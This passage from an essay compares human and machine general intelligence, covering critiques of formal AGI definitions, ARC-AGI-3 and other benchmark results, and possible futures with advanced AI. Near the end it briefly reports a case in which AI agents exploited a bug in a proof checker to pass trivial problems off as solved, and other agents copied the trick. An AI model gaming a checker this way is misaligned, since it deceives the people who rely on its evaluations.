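The choice of tasks probably matters more for machines than for people. More than a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on others, so two sensible mixtures of tests will tend to rank people in a similar order. Hernández-Orallo asks whether AI systems must follow this pattern as they improve, or could become more powerful without becoming more general. A machine that is excellent at arithmetic but very bad at laundry could rank above or below people, depending on how much weight each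 task is given.

### Is generality too fragile to compare?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) argues that claims about general intelligence mean nothing until someone specifies the tasks, how likely each one is, how to score them and what resources the agent may use. Majumdar defines AGI by nine requirements relative to these choices, including breadth (performing well enough on all but a small share of tasks), transferring skills to new tasks and coping with small changes. Majumdar concludes that there is no absolute notion of AGI, and that predicting when it will arrive without naming the tasks is a "category error".

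Majumdar is right that these choices need stating, and notes that human competence also depends on the tasks. But the paper makes stronger claims that several of its proofs do not support.

To show that AGI is relative to the task distribution, Majumdar compares a distribution containing only a task the agent passes with one containing only a task it fails. The agent's status can differ between the two, but nobody would use a single task to test for generality. The proof is therefore no reason to expect the agent's status to change between two realistic distributions.

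Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can destroy AGI, but this is true only for an agent that already fails at as many tasks as it is allowed to. The proof adds a task that the agent fails and gives it a probability greater than the allowed share of failures. If an agent may fail at 5% of tasks, the shift in the proof is therefore larger than 5%. If the agent currently fails at 1%, a shift that moves less than 4% of the probability can't push it over the limit.

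A theorem about transfer compares an agent's average score on $n$ practice tasks with its expected score on new ones. The expected gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

where $I$ measures how much information the trained agent retains about the particular tasks it practised on. With 10,000 tasks and $I=50$, the gap is at most 0.1, and with $I=0.5$ it is at most 0.01. Majumdar infers that if $I$ is small, success in practice can't reliably show that an agent will succeed at new tasks. The formula implies the opposite, because a smaller $I$ guarantees a smaller gap. It also covers only new tasks from the same distribution, so it sets no limit on transfer to other kinds of task.

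Another correct theorem is that an agent's lowest possible average score, over all distributions of tasks, is its score on its worst task. An agent that scores at least 0.7 on every task therefore meets a standard of 0.6 under every distribution, which contradicts Majumdar's conclusion that no standard of performance can be independent of the distribution. For the same reason, a machine that dominates humans on a class of tasks scores at least as high as they do under any weighting of that class.

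Majumdar's robustness requirement allows small changes to harm an agent's performance on a limited share of tasks, but the proof works only if that share is zero. If the limit is 5%, for example, an agent whose performance suffers on 1% of tasks meets the requirement, yet the proof counts it as a failure.

Majumdar then argues that no finite set of observations can settle whether an agent qualifies if we know nothing about the distribution. In the proof, he compares a distribution on which the agent can succeed every time with one on which it fails slightly too often, and claims that an evaluator can only guess between them. Yet if the agent fails at 6% of tasks in the second case, an evaluator who watches 100 tasks has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one failure. A weaker claim is true: however many tasks we test, some failure rates will be too close to tell apart reliably, such as 5%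 and 5.0001%.

Majumdar's last main theorem is that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can answer a nontrivial question about the behaviour of all programs. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents must stay within fixed limits on time and memory. If there are finitely many tasks and every run has to end within the limit, a tester could in principle work out how each agent would do on every task. The problem might be undecidable for an infinite set of tasks, but Majumdar doesn't prove this. Even if the theorem were correctly proved, people could still test a particular machine.

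The size of the lead mostly determines how easily a change in task weights can reverse a comparison between humans and machines. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others changes the lead by at most 0.02. A machine with an average lead of 0.1 therefore stays ahead unless at least 5% of the weight moves. If it leads by only 0.004 and scores below humans on at least one task, moving slightly more than 0.2% of the weight could put humans ahead.

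## How humans and machines compare when tested on many environments

Theory does not settle whether machines can outperform people in human environments, so researchers give both the same tasks and compare the results. Each test samples from a class of environments, and its results apply only to that class. Early tests sampled, or tried to sample, from the class of all computable environments, while recent tests use classes built around people.

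### Randomly generated environments

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned universal intelligence into a practical test by using random programs as environments. The programs are written in BF, a language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction that produces a random value. A computer generates each program by picking symbols at random until the program ends. Every extra symbol makes a particular program less likely, so simpler environments get more weight without anyone having to compute Kolmogorov complexity.

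In each round, the program reads the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They threw out any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, because no general method can tell a slow program from one that will never finish.

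They then tested several learning algorithms, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the algorithms ranked as they expected. An approximation to AIXI scored highest, followed by three versions of an algorithm called Q-learning, then an agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores everything it observes, and finally an agent that acts at random. In shorter trials the AIXI approximation did worse because it learns slowly, but the others kept their order. Small changes to the language made no important difference. This is encouraging, since the choice of reference machine can greatly distort the scores, but the tests covered only one simple language and its close variants.

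Legg and Veness did not test people, who might have struggled. Many of the environments defined by programs of about 30 symbols or more looked incomprehensible even to the two researchers.

In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with an algorithm in simpler environments. Legg and Veness describe each environment as having three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and rewarding and punishing states that changed along a fixed random path. People did no better than basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state and updates the table as rewards arrive.

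If there are nine states and three actions in each, the table contains 27 numbers. A computer stores them exactly, while a person has to keep them in her head. Her knowledge of objects, causes and other people doesn't help, because the connections are random. Legg and Veness also suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

The same table of 27 numbers could not make a cup of tea or follow a conversation. The result is therefore better evidence about the environments than about the players, because the environments don't test the abilities that set people apart from very simple programs.

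Legg and Veness considered a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would come up in the test about as often as it does in life. They expected such a machine to be far harder to develop than a simple one. The more recent tests get closer to human environments by using games that people design for other people.

### Puzzle games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 puzzle games from an organisation that Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win. A Q-learning table could not hold an entry for each of the roughly $10^{4932}$ possible pictures, so the player has to recognise new pictures as similar to earlier ones.

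The designers wanted to test reasoning rather than acquired knowledge, so they allowed basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can bounce off each other, but no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This practical test is related to Kolmogorov complexity, since a short joint solution means that the two games share most of their structure.

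The foundation measured human performance by paying 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game without having seen it before, not that a typical person would solve them all.

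For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so matching the baseline everywhere is harder than matching the average participant. An agent that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 1. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the agent does not finish counts as zero.

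The squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent scores about 6% if it finishes every level with four times as many actions as the baseline, but also if it matches people on levels that carry 6% of the weight and fails all the others.

The best models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. The April version of the paper uses the median instead, and Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. Scores then rose quickly, according to figures in Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

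| Model | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

A harness is the software that shows the model each picture and passes its moves back to the game. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps the notes a model writes but deletes the rest of its reasoning after each move. A person in the same position would forget everything between moves except what she had written down.

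ARC Prize also ran Astra in a second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses it when the record gets too long. Astra's best score rose to 99.9%. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, presumably because Astra did not have to work out the same things repeatedly.

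In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features also produced similar gains for GPT-5.6 Sol. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses.

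The standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. The second harness seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In his response to OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but accepts general settings that are available to every customer.

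A harness of the kind he objects to can be very misleading. With one built by researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% came from the researchers, who built the harness after studying a few of the public games.

With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games.

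The result depends on counting actions, so a model can compute for any length of time between moves without losing points. The 99.9% run cost \$18,817 for 55 games, or about \$340 a game, while human participants received about \$13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore outperformed people at learning from few moves, but it was a more expensive way to solve the puzzles.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. It describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed goals and rules that involve no chance, unlike most of life. Within those limits, this set of games hardly favours machines, since the designers removed every game that people could not solve.

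### Games that people play for fun

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a much broader class, made up of every game that people could design for other people to enjoy. They would weight each game by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. They contrast this with Legg and Hutter's weights, which would go mostly to games that nobody would build or want to play.

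Nobody can sample that whole class, so the researchers started from the top charts of Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam. They kept popular games that a player can pick up within minutes and that need little specialised knowledge, which ruled out poker, for example. A language model then wrote a simplified version of each game, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked. They produced 100 games this way, spending about half an hour on each.

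Each of the 106 human participants played ten of the games for two minutes. Seven AI models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played all 100 games. Because the models are too slow to play in real time, the game paused every second while the model chose its next moves. On a scale where the median human score is 100, the best model scored 8.5.

The models got about a tenth of the human score overall, but their results varied by game. They achieved almost nothing on 30–40% of the games, reached 10–30% of the human level on most of the others, and beat the median person in a handful of easy games.

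The method of averaging also matters. Ying and colleagues used the geometric mean, which stops a few huge scores from dominating the result but punishes failures severely. Consider a model that matches people in half the games and scores nothing in the rest. The researchers count anything below 1 as 1, so its result is

$$\sqrt{100\times 1}=10$$

whereas its ordinary average would be about 50. Both numbers are correct, but they give very different impressions of how far behind the model is.

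The models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games, where speed hardly matters, so slow reactions don't seem to explain most of the gap. They had most trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules. They came close to human scores mainly in games that rely heavily on only one ability, and fell further behind as a game required more abilities at once. Even with the pauses, many of the models needed at least 20 minutes for two minutes of play.

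The study tested GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, which are older than the models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, so we can't infer from it how GPT-6 Astra would do. The sample is also narrow, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. It consists of casual games that people can learn quickly, with no long strategy games or stories that unfold over weeks.

### Good at one thing, bad at the next

A newer test shows that a score on one class of environments may be a poor guide to scores on another. On 2 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis announced GDPx, a collection of long work tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. An AI agent has up to eight hours for each task and may have to find what it needs among thousands of files. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with only 12%. Astra, which had solved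 nearly all the puzzle games two months earlier, scored 9.6%, and every model scored zero in law.

Some of these failures reflect what companies allow their models to do. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and Astra, and that Astra ranks first if we leave out the three fields where the filters intervened. We would also need scores from lawyers and bankers on the same tasks to know how far the models trail people, because most professionals might also fail an eight-hour task that every model fails.

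The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect such uneven results. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the common picture in which AI advances along a single scale, from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But there are a great many goals and environments, and they see no way to sort and weight them that isn't arbitrary. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one could give a very different number.

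Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, write of a "continuum of machine intelligence" that ends in the ideal agent AIXI.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in patterns that we don't see in people. In people, skill at IQ puzzles may go along with other abilities. A language model can score above the human average on an IQ test without having those abilities, so we can infer little from its score about what else it can do.

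Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, and an image-recognition program will then mislabel it. Critics have taken this as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the program responds to features people can't see. People have blind spots too, they point out, and we don't conclude from optical illusions that humans lack general intelligence.

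Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no single number captures all this, but we can define superintelligence without one. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires a machine to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such a machine much less likely than AI that is superhuman in some ways and deficient in others. They expect people to remain better than AI at some things as long as human brains and AI work differently. This is plausible, but it does not follow from their argument against a single scale. Differences in design explain why two minds have different strengths, but not why each must be better than the other at something.

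The human advantages they cite may also not last. One is manual dexterity, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting parts takes much less dexterity than dressing a toddler, though.

### Tests that wear out

Chollet's first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019 and remained difficult for AI until 2024. The second, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on it. ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for about six months. Once the best models score close to 100%, a test can no longer rank them or measure further improvement.

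A rising score can mean that models have become more capable in general, or that companies have trained them on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that such training partly explains the rising scores on its first two tests. Those puzzles encode colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used this code correctly in its reasoning, although the testers' prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. A company could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and learn from the solutions that a program confirms as correct.

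To make this harder, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. Practice may still have helped Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

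Ying and colleagues try to solve this problem by publishing only a tenth of their games. They also plan to keep adding new games as they are released, and can ask players to invent variants. This should make it harder for a model to memorise the games, but a company could still train its models on thousands of other casual games. If that training also made the models good at games nobody had yet written, it would be hard to call the training cheating, since people who play a lot of games also get better at new ones.

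Tests like ARC-AGI-3 are also biased in favor of people. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and designs a new version when machines catch up. This is useful for finding weaknesses in AI, but people will be far ahead whenever a new version comes out. A test made up of mental arithmetic and chess would have the opposite bias. To estimate how machines compare with people overall, we would need a sample of human tasks chosen without regard to who is good at them.

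### What a score can refute

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a machine can enter an unfamiliar game, work out its goal and finish it in fewer moves than people typically need. Its results on the private games are evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on truly new material, at least for puzzles of this kind. They could fairly reply that a game with fixed rules is not a complex system in their sense, so Astra's score does not refute what they say about conversations or economies.

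If a machine beat people in all of 55 environments drawn at random from some class, we could be 95% confident that it would lose in no more than about 5% of that class. That might be enough to say that it wins in "virtually all" of the class, but the result would not extend to other kinds of environment. For example, we could not infer from wins at even 55,000 puzzle games whether the machine could calm a frightened patient.

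A single failure shows only that a machine isn't better than people at everything, which it doesn't need to be to count as superintelligent. Widespread failure is more serious, but it doesn't prove that superintelligence is impossible, because a test covers only the machines that take it. For example, every leading model tested on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 scored below 1%, but by September Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

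Low scores can also come from fixable problems in the setup, such as a harness that deletes the model's reasoning or a filter that blocks its answers. If models still score zero on the legal tasks after several more years, despite better tools and a strong commercial incentive to improve, that would be good evidence that the methods of the time don't work for legal tasks. It would not rule out other methods. People do this work, so at least one kind of physical system can.

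## Which futures with advanced AI remain possible

Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 compare people and machines on tasks that exist now, but advanced AI would change those tasks. A lawyer whose opponents all use superhuman software would face a different environment from a lawyer today, even if the law stayed the same. Any claim about the future therefore depends on whether the "realistic" environments include ones that AI has changed.

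### Ruled out by proof or by definition

Suppose someone defines the realistic environments as those that people faced in 2026. None of them contains a million AI scientists or a large company without human employees. The definition leaves these things out, but that doesn't show they can't happen. Similarly, a list of every journey people made in 1880 would include none by aeroplane, but it wouldn't show that aeroplanes were impossible.

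Theorems rule out much less, but what they rule out doesn't depend on how we define "realistic". No future contains a program that correctly predicts every computable sequence, because a second program can always generate the opposite of what the first predicts. An agent also can't average better than 50% across both versions of the choice between two identical doors.

Fixing the tasks in advance is still the right way to run a fair contest, but forecasters have to account for the tasks changing.

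Genewein and colleagues also have to specify what technology the humans in the comparison can use, because people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. Their standard therefore gives the human experts only the technology of 2010. A machine that meets this standard might not outperform people who have the AI available at the time. They also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance.

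### When the world speeds up with the agent

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world that runs on ever faster computers. If the computers become 1,000 times faster, the programs do 1,000 years of work in one of our years. But if their surroundings speed up equally, the programs notice no difference. Their universal intelligence doesn't change either, because it is measured over rounds of interaction, not seconds.

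The effect is different if only the agent or only its environment speeds up.

| What speeds up | Effect on the agent's decisions |
|---|---|
| Agent and environment equally | None, except that they happen sooner by an outside clock |
| Agent only | More thought, but less new information for each hour of thinking |
| Environment only | More information, but less thought about each observation |

An AI working in our world would mostly be in the middle position, because patients and chemical reactions don't speed up when it does. It could plan more carefully between observations, though Hutter suspects there is a limit to what thought can achieve with little information.

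People outside the simulation would find it hard to judge the programs' intelligence. They could record events and replay them in slow motion, but would eventually fall too far behind. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed data looks like random noise, so a very advanced society might look like noise from outside. People could still test whether the programs did useful things for them, but they might learn little about what else the programs could do.

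Hutter also discusses an argument that computers could become infinitely fast in a finite time. Suppose each doubling of speed takes two years of research, and AIs that run on the latest computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the total is

$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots=4 \text{ years}$$

After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times faster and less than two days of the four years remain. Hutter expects physics to prevent infinite speed, but notes that today's computers are very far from the physical limits.

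The argument also depends on every part of the research speeding up. If building factories and waiting for experiments takes one of the original two years, and still takes a year for each later doubling, ten doublings take about 12 years. Progress would still be rapid, but its speed would not approach infinity.

Universal intelligence has a maximum, but this would protect humans from runaway growth only if they were already close to it. Hutter illustrates this with games. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that is easy to find. Chess has one too, but it needs so much computation that programs can keep getting closer without reaching it. Hutter doubts that humans are near the maximum of intelligence, though he can't rule it out. He adds that even there, a tiny lead might decide who wins, as split seconds do in a race.

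### A world that contains the agent

Standard AIXI cannot represent a future in which other agents like it exist, or even one in which it is part of the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who affects the game by pressing buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating her. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world it acts on, and people can switch off that computer or copy or replace the program.

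In simplified terms, the difficulty is that AIXI considers only computable environments. It chooses actions by weighing all of them, which no program can do, so a world that includes AIXI's actions is not computable. AIXI therefore gives that world zero probability, whatever it observes.

Adding the missing world to AIXI's hypotheses does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why with two players. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies the other might use, and each plays the best response to their own list. If Ann's strategy is not on Bob's list, he can add it. But this may change his best response, so Ann has to add his new strategy, which may change hers, and so on. They need lists that already include the best responses to those lists.

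Researchers have constructed such lists using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output. It can do this even for programs that consult the same oracle. A program could use the oracle to predict whether its own output will be 1, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 half the time. With such an oracle, a modified AIXI can consider worlds that contain other agents of its own kind.

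Meulemans and colleagues also make the agent part of what it predicts. Their agents have hypotheses about whole universes, which include their own actions, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an AI must each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they don't. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that regards its copy's choice as independent of its own will refuse, because refusing pays more whatever the copy does. One that expects the copy to make the same choice with probability $s$ compares

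$$3s \quad\text{with}\quad s+5(1-s)$$

and cooperates if $s$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational. If AIs do reason this way, thousands of copies of one model might cooperate more readily than thousands of strangers.

Wyeth and Hutter tested a simpler repair, in which Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence containing both the agent's actions and its observations. They proved that this can fail even in an environment that repeats each action back to the agent, if an adversary picks the actions. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. They prefer the version with a reflective oracle, but it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear what it implies about AIs that improve themselves.

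These worlds are not impossible just because AIXI cannot represent them. Copies of the same chess program, for example, play each other every day. Hutter's definition of AIXI's hypothesis class excludes worlds with several AIXIs, but the later work shows that a different definition can include similar worlds.

### Four possible futures

The theorems leave at least four kinds of future open, and each needs an assumption that the theorems don't supply.

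| Future | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| One system outperforms humans at nearly everything | A single design can learn nearly all human skills at an affordable cost |
| Many specialists work together | Someone or something can divide problems among them and combine their answers |
| Groups of human-level systems outperform human organisations | Copies are cheap, and important problems can be split up |
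| Progress levels off | Costs rise faster than benefits, people stop it, or physical limits take effect early |

These futures can overlap. For example, individual systems could stop improving while groups of them continued to get better.

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, groups of AIs, and recursive improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI. Progress on one pathway could speed up the others.

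They estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, spending 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these increase effective computing about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. If the trends lasted a decade, effective computing would grow ten-billion-fold. Nobody knows how much more capable this would make AI. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, ability grows by equal steps each year, but if ability is proportional to computing, it grows tenfold each year. More computing is also of little use without a good method. Chess programs are strong because they search selectively, and an exhaustive search would not get far just by using more computing.

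New kinds of algorithms are even harder to forecast, because anyone who could describe one in detail would already have done much of the work of discovering it.

Recursive improvement can involve better code and chips, better data for the next model to learn from, or a better division of labour among AIs. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points of ability. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points, but if each adds 10% more, the total gain after 50 rounds is over 11,000 points. Genewein and colleagues say that AI already speeds up some AI research, but that nobody understands recursive improvement well enough to know which pattern to expect.

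According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. One of his objections is that expecting something special to happen at the human level of intelligence is human-centred. That level does matter in one respect, because an AI as good as human researchers could take over their work. But this doesn't guarantee that each round of improvement will add more than the last.

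### Specialists and ensembles

Hoel and Goldfeder and colleagues argue that finite minds have to specialise. Even if they are right, AI that is not very general could still be powerful. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a simple model of this in a 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He imagined AIs with social, spatial and scientific abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI's power is the product of the three, so a severe weakness in any of them greatly reduces it. He then supposed that three different AIs take the same effort to build.

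| Social, spatial and scientific ability | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

In Armstrong's example, the most specialised AI is the most powerful, even though power is calculated by multiplying three abilities together, which favours balance. Among AIs whose abilities add up to 30, the one with three 10s has the most power. The specialist is more powerful still because the same effort gives it 110 points in total. If that effort could instead build an AI with 14 in each ability, the generalist would be more powerful, at 2,744. Armstrong invented the amounts of effort to show what is possible, and he remained convinced that general intelligence is possible too.

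A specialist like this would not be a superintelligence, since it is weak in two of the three areas, but it could still overpower people who had 10 in each. Armstrong therefore suggested that the most dangerous AI might have only minimal generality and an overwhelming advantage in one area. A commenter pointed out that a person can supply the generality. If someone with 10 in each area could make full use of a tool with 100 in one of them, their combined power would be 10,000.

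Armstrong considered a case in which two specialist AIs are less powerful together than either is alone, because different kinds of mind are hard to connect. One AI has abilities (100, 5, 5) and the other has (5, 100, 5), so each has a power of 2,500. A perfect combination would have abilities (100, 100, 5) and a power of 50,000, but if the combination reached only (21, 21, 5), its power would be 2,205.

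Another commenter illustrated the difficulty with an expedition like Columbus's. Its leader has to decide how much time to spend on raising money at court, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Specialists can answer questions in their own fields, but someone still has to balance their demands. Good methods exist for combining several predictions of the same thing, but they don't show how a social expert and a shipbuilder should work together.

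Human history offers some evidence against the drawbacks Armstrong describes. As a commenter observed, people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any species that specialised in them. This suggests that building a general learner and letting it specialise can be effective. Armstrong replied that humans took a long time to become powerful and depended on each generation adding to what earlier ones knew.

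The human brain is also the basis for an argument that advanced AI will be an ensemble of narrow systems. Brains have specialised circuits for tasks such as recognising faces, and they form new ones when people learn to type or play chess. On this view, brains would not need so many specialised circuits if one simple method worked well everywhere. The patterns in different parts of the world must therefore differ a great deal, and an AI will need separate methods for them too. An ensemble has a greater advantage over a single method when the trade-offs between skills are stronger.

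This is a reasonable guess about how an AI might work inside, but the evidence is limited. Evolution had to build on earlier brains, so the human brain's structure may partly reflect that history. The brain's process for forming new circuits is general, since the same brain can learn chess, typing and the violin. An ensemble can also be broadly superhuman as long as its parts work well together. Strong trade-offs would therefore affect the design of advanced AI more than its chances of outperforming people.

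### Many copies of a human-level system

Groups of AI systems could also outperform human organisations, even if no member were a genius. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold each year, even if spending on computers stopped growing. At that rate, work that costs \$1 billion today would cost about \$250,000 in six years and slightly less than \$1,000 in ten. Human-level AI, if anyone builds it, could therefore become cheap enough to run in enormous numbers.

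Such groups of AIs would have advantages over companies of people. Their members could copy one another's memories exactly, and an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But human groups benefit from their members' different skills, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows how much a group of near-identical AIs would gain. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but that decisions do not clearly improve as more individuals take part.

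The benefit of running more copies of an AI also depends on how much of a task they can share. Suppose a project takes one worker 100 days, and 90 days of the work can be shared while the other 10 must be done in sequence. A thousand copies would finish in just over 10 days, and a million would be hardly any faster. Faster copies could shorten the remaining 10 days, unless that time is spent waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set.

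### A plateau

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that might slow or stop progress, and something that might overcome each of them.

| Possible bottleneck | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations and the AI's own experience |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI, and greater efficiency |
| Neural networks are not enough | New methods |
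| Research gets harder | AI that does more of the research |
| AI can't form concepts beyond human ones | Learning directly from the world, or working in groups |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman work fast enough | AI that helps with evaluation |
| People deliberately slow AI down | Economic and military competition |

Research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. But if effective computing grows tenfold a year, 18 times as many AI researchers could be run at the same cost after little more than a year, though they would still have to wait for their experiments.

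AI learns mostly from things people have already described, which raises the worry that it may not form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on science from before Newton, and think it would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity. But a person who had read only those texts would almost certainly fail too, because physicists needed centuries of new experiments and mathematics to develop the theory. A fairer test would let the AI do experiments as well.

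Evaluation is a problem because a system can learn to satisfy a faulty test instead of doing the work. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents had to prove difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott. The next model would have learned to cheat if developers had trained it on every answer the checker accepted.

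Even if AI overcomes all these bottlenecks, some limits will remain:

- **Physics:** No signal can travel faster than light, so a message from London to Sydney takes at least 0.05 seconds. Physics also limits how much information fits into a given space.
- **Real time:** An experiment takes as long as it takes if no computer can simulate it accurately enough.
- **Matter:** Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
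- **Ignorance:** Measurements are never perfectly precise, and many facts are unknown.
- **Complexity:** Some problems need more steps than any computer could carry out.
- **Logic:** No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Humans face the same limits, and none of them sets the maximum near human ability. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near that point, at least if we count groups of AIs. If it does, cost, a lack of data or a political decision seems a more likely cause than physics. In 2012 Hutter thought the most likely obstacle to runaway progress was people's unwillingness to continue, though he didn't consider it very likely.

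We also can't infer from the limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or develop fusion power. It could not play provably perfect chess by searching every possible game, but programs already beat every human without such a search. To rule out a practical achievement, we would usually need to know that no good approximation is possible. Genewein and colleagues note that for many problems, the only way to find out whether a good approximation exists may be to look for one.

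### Dates, probabilities and safety

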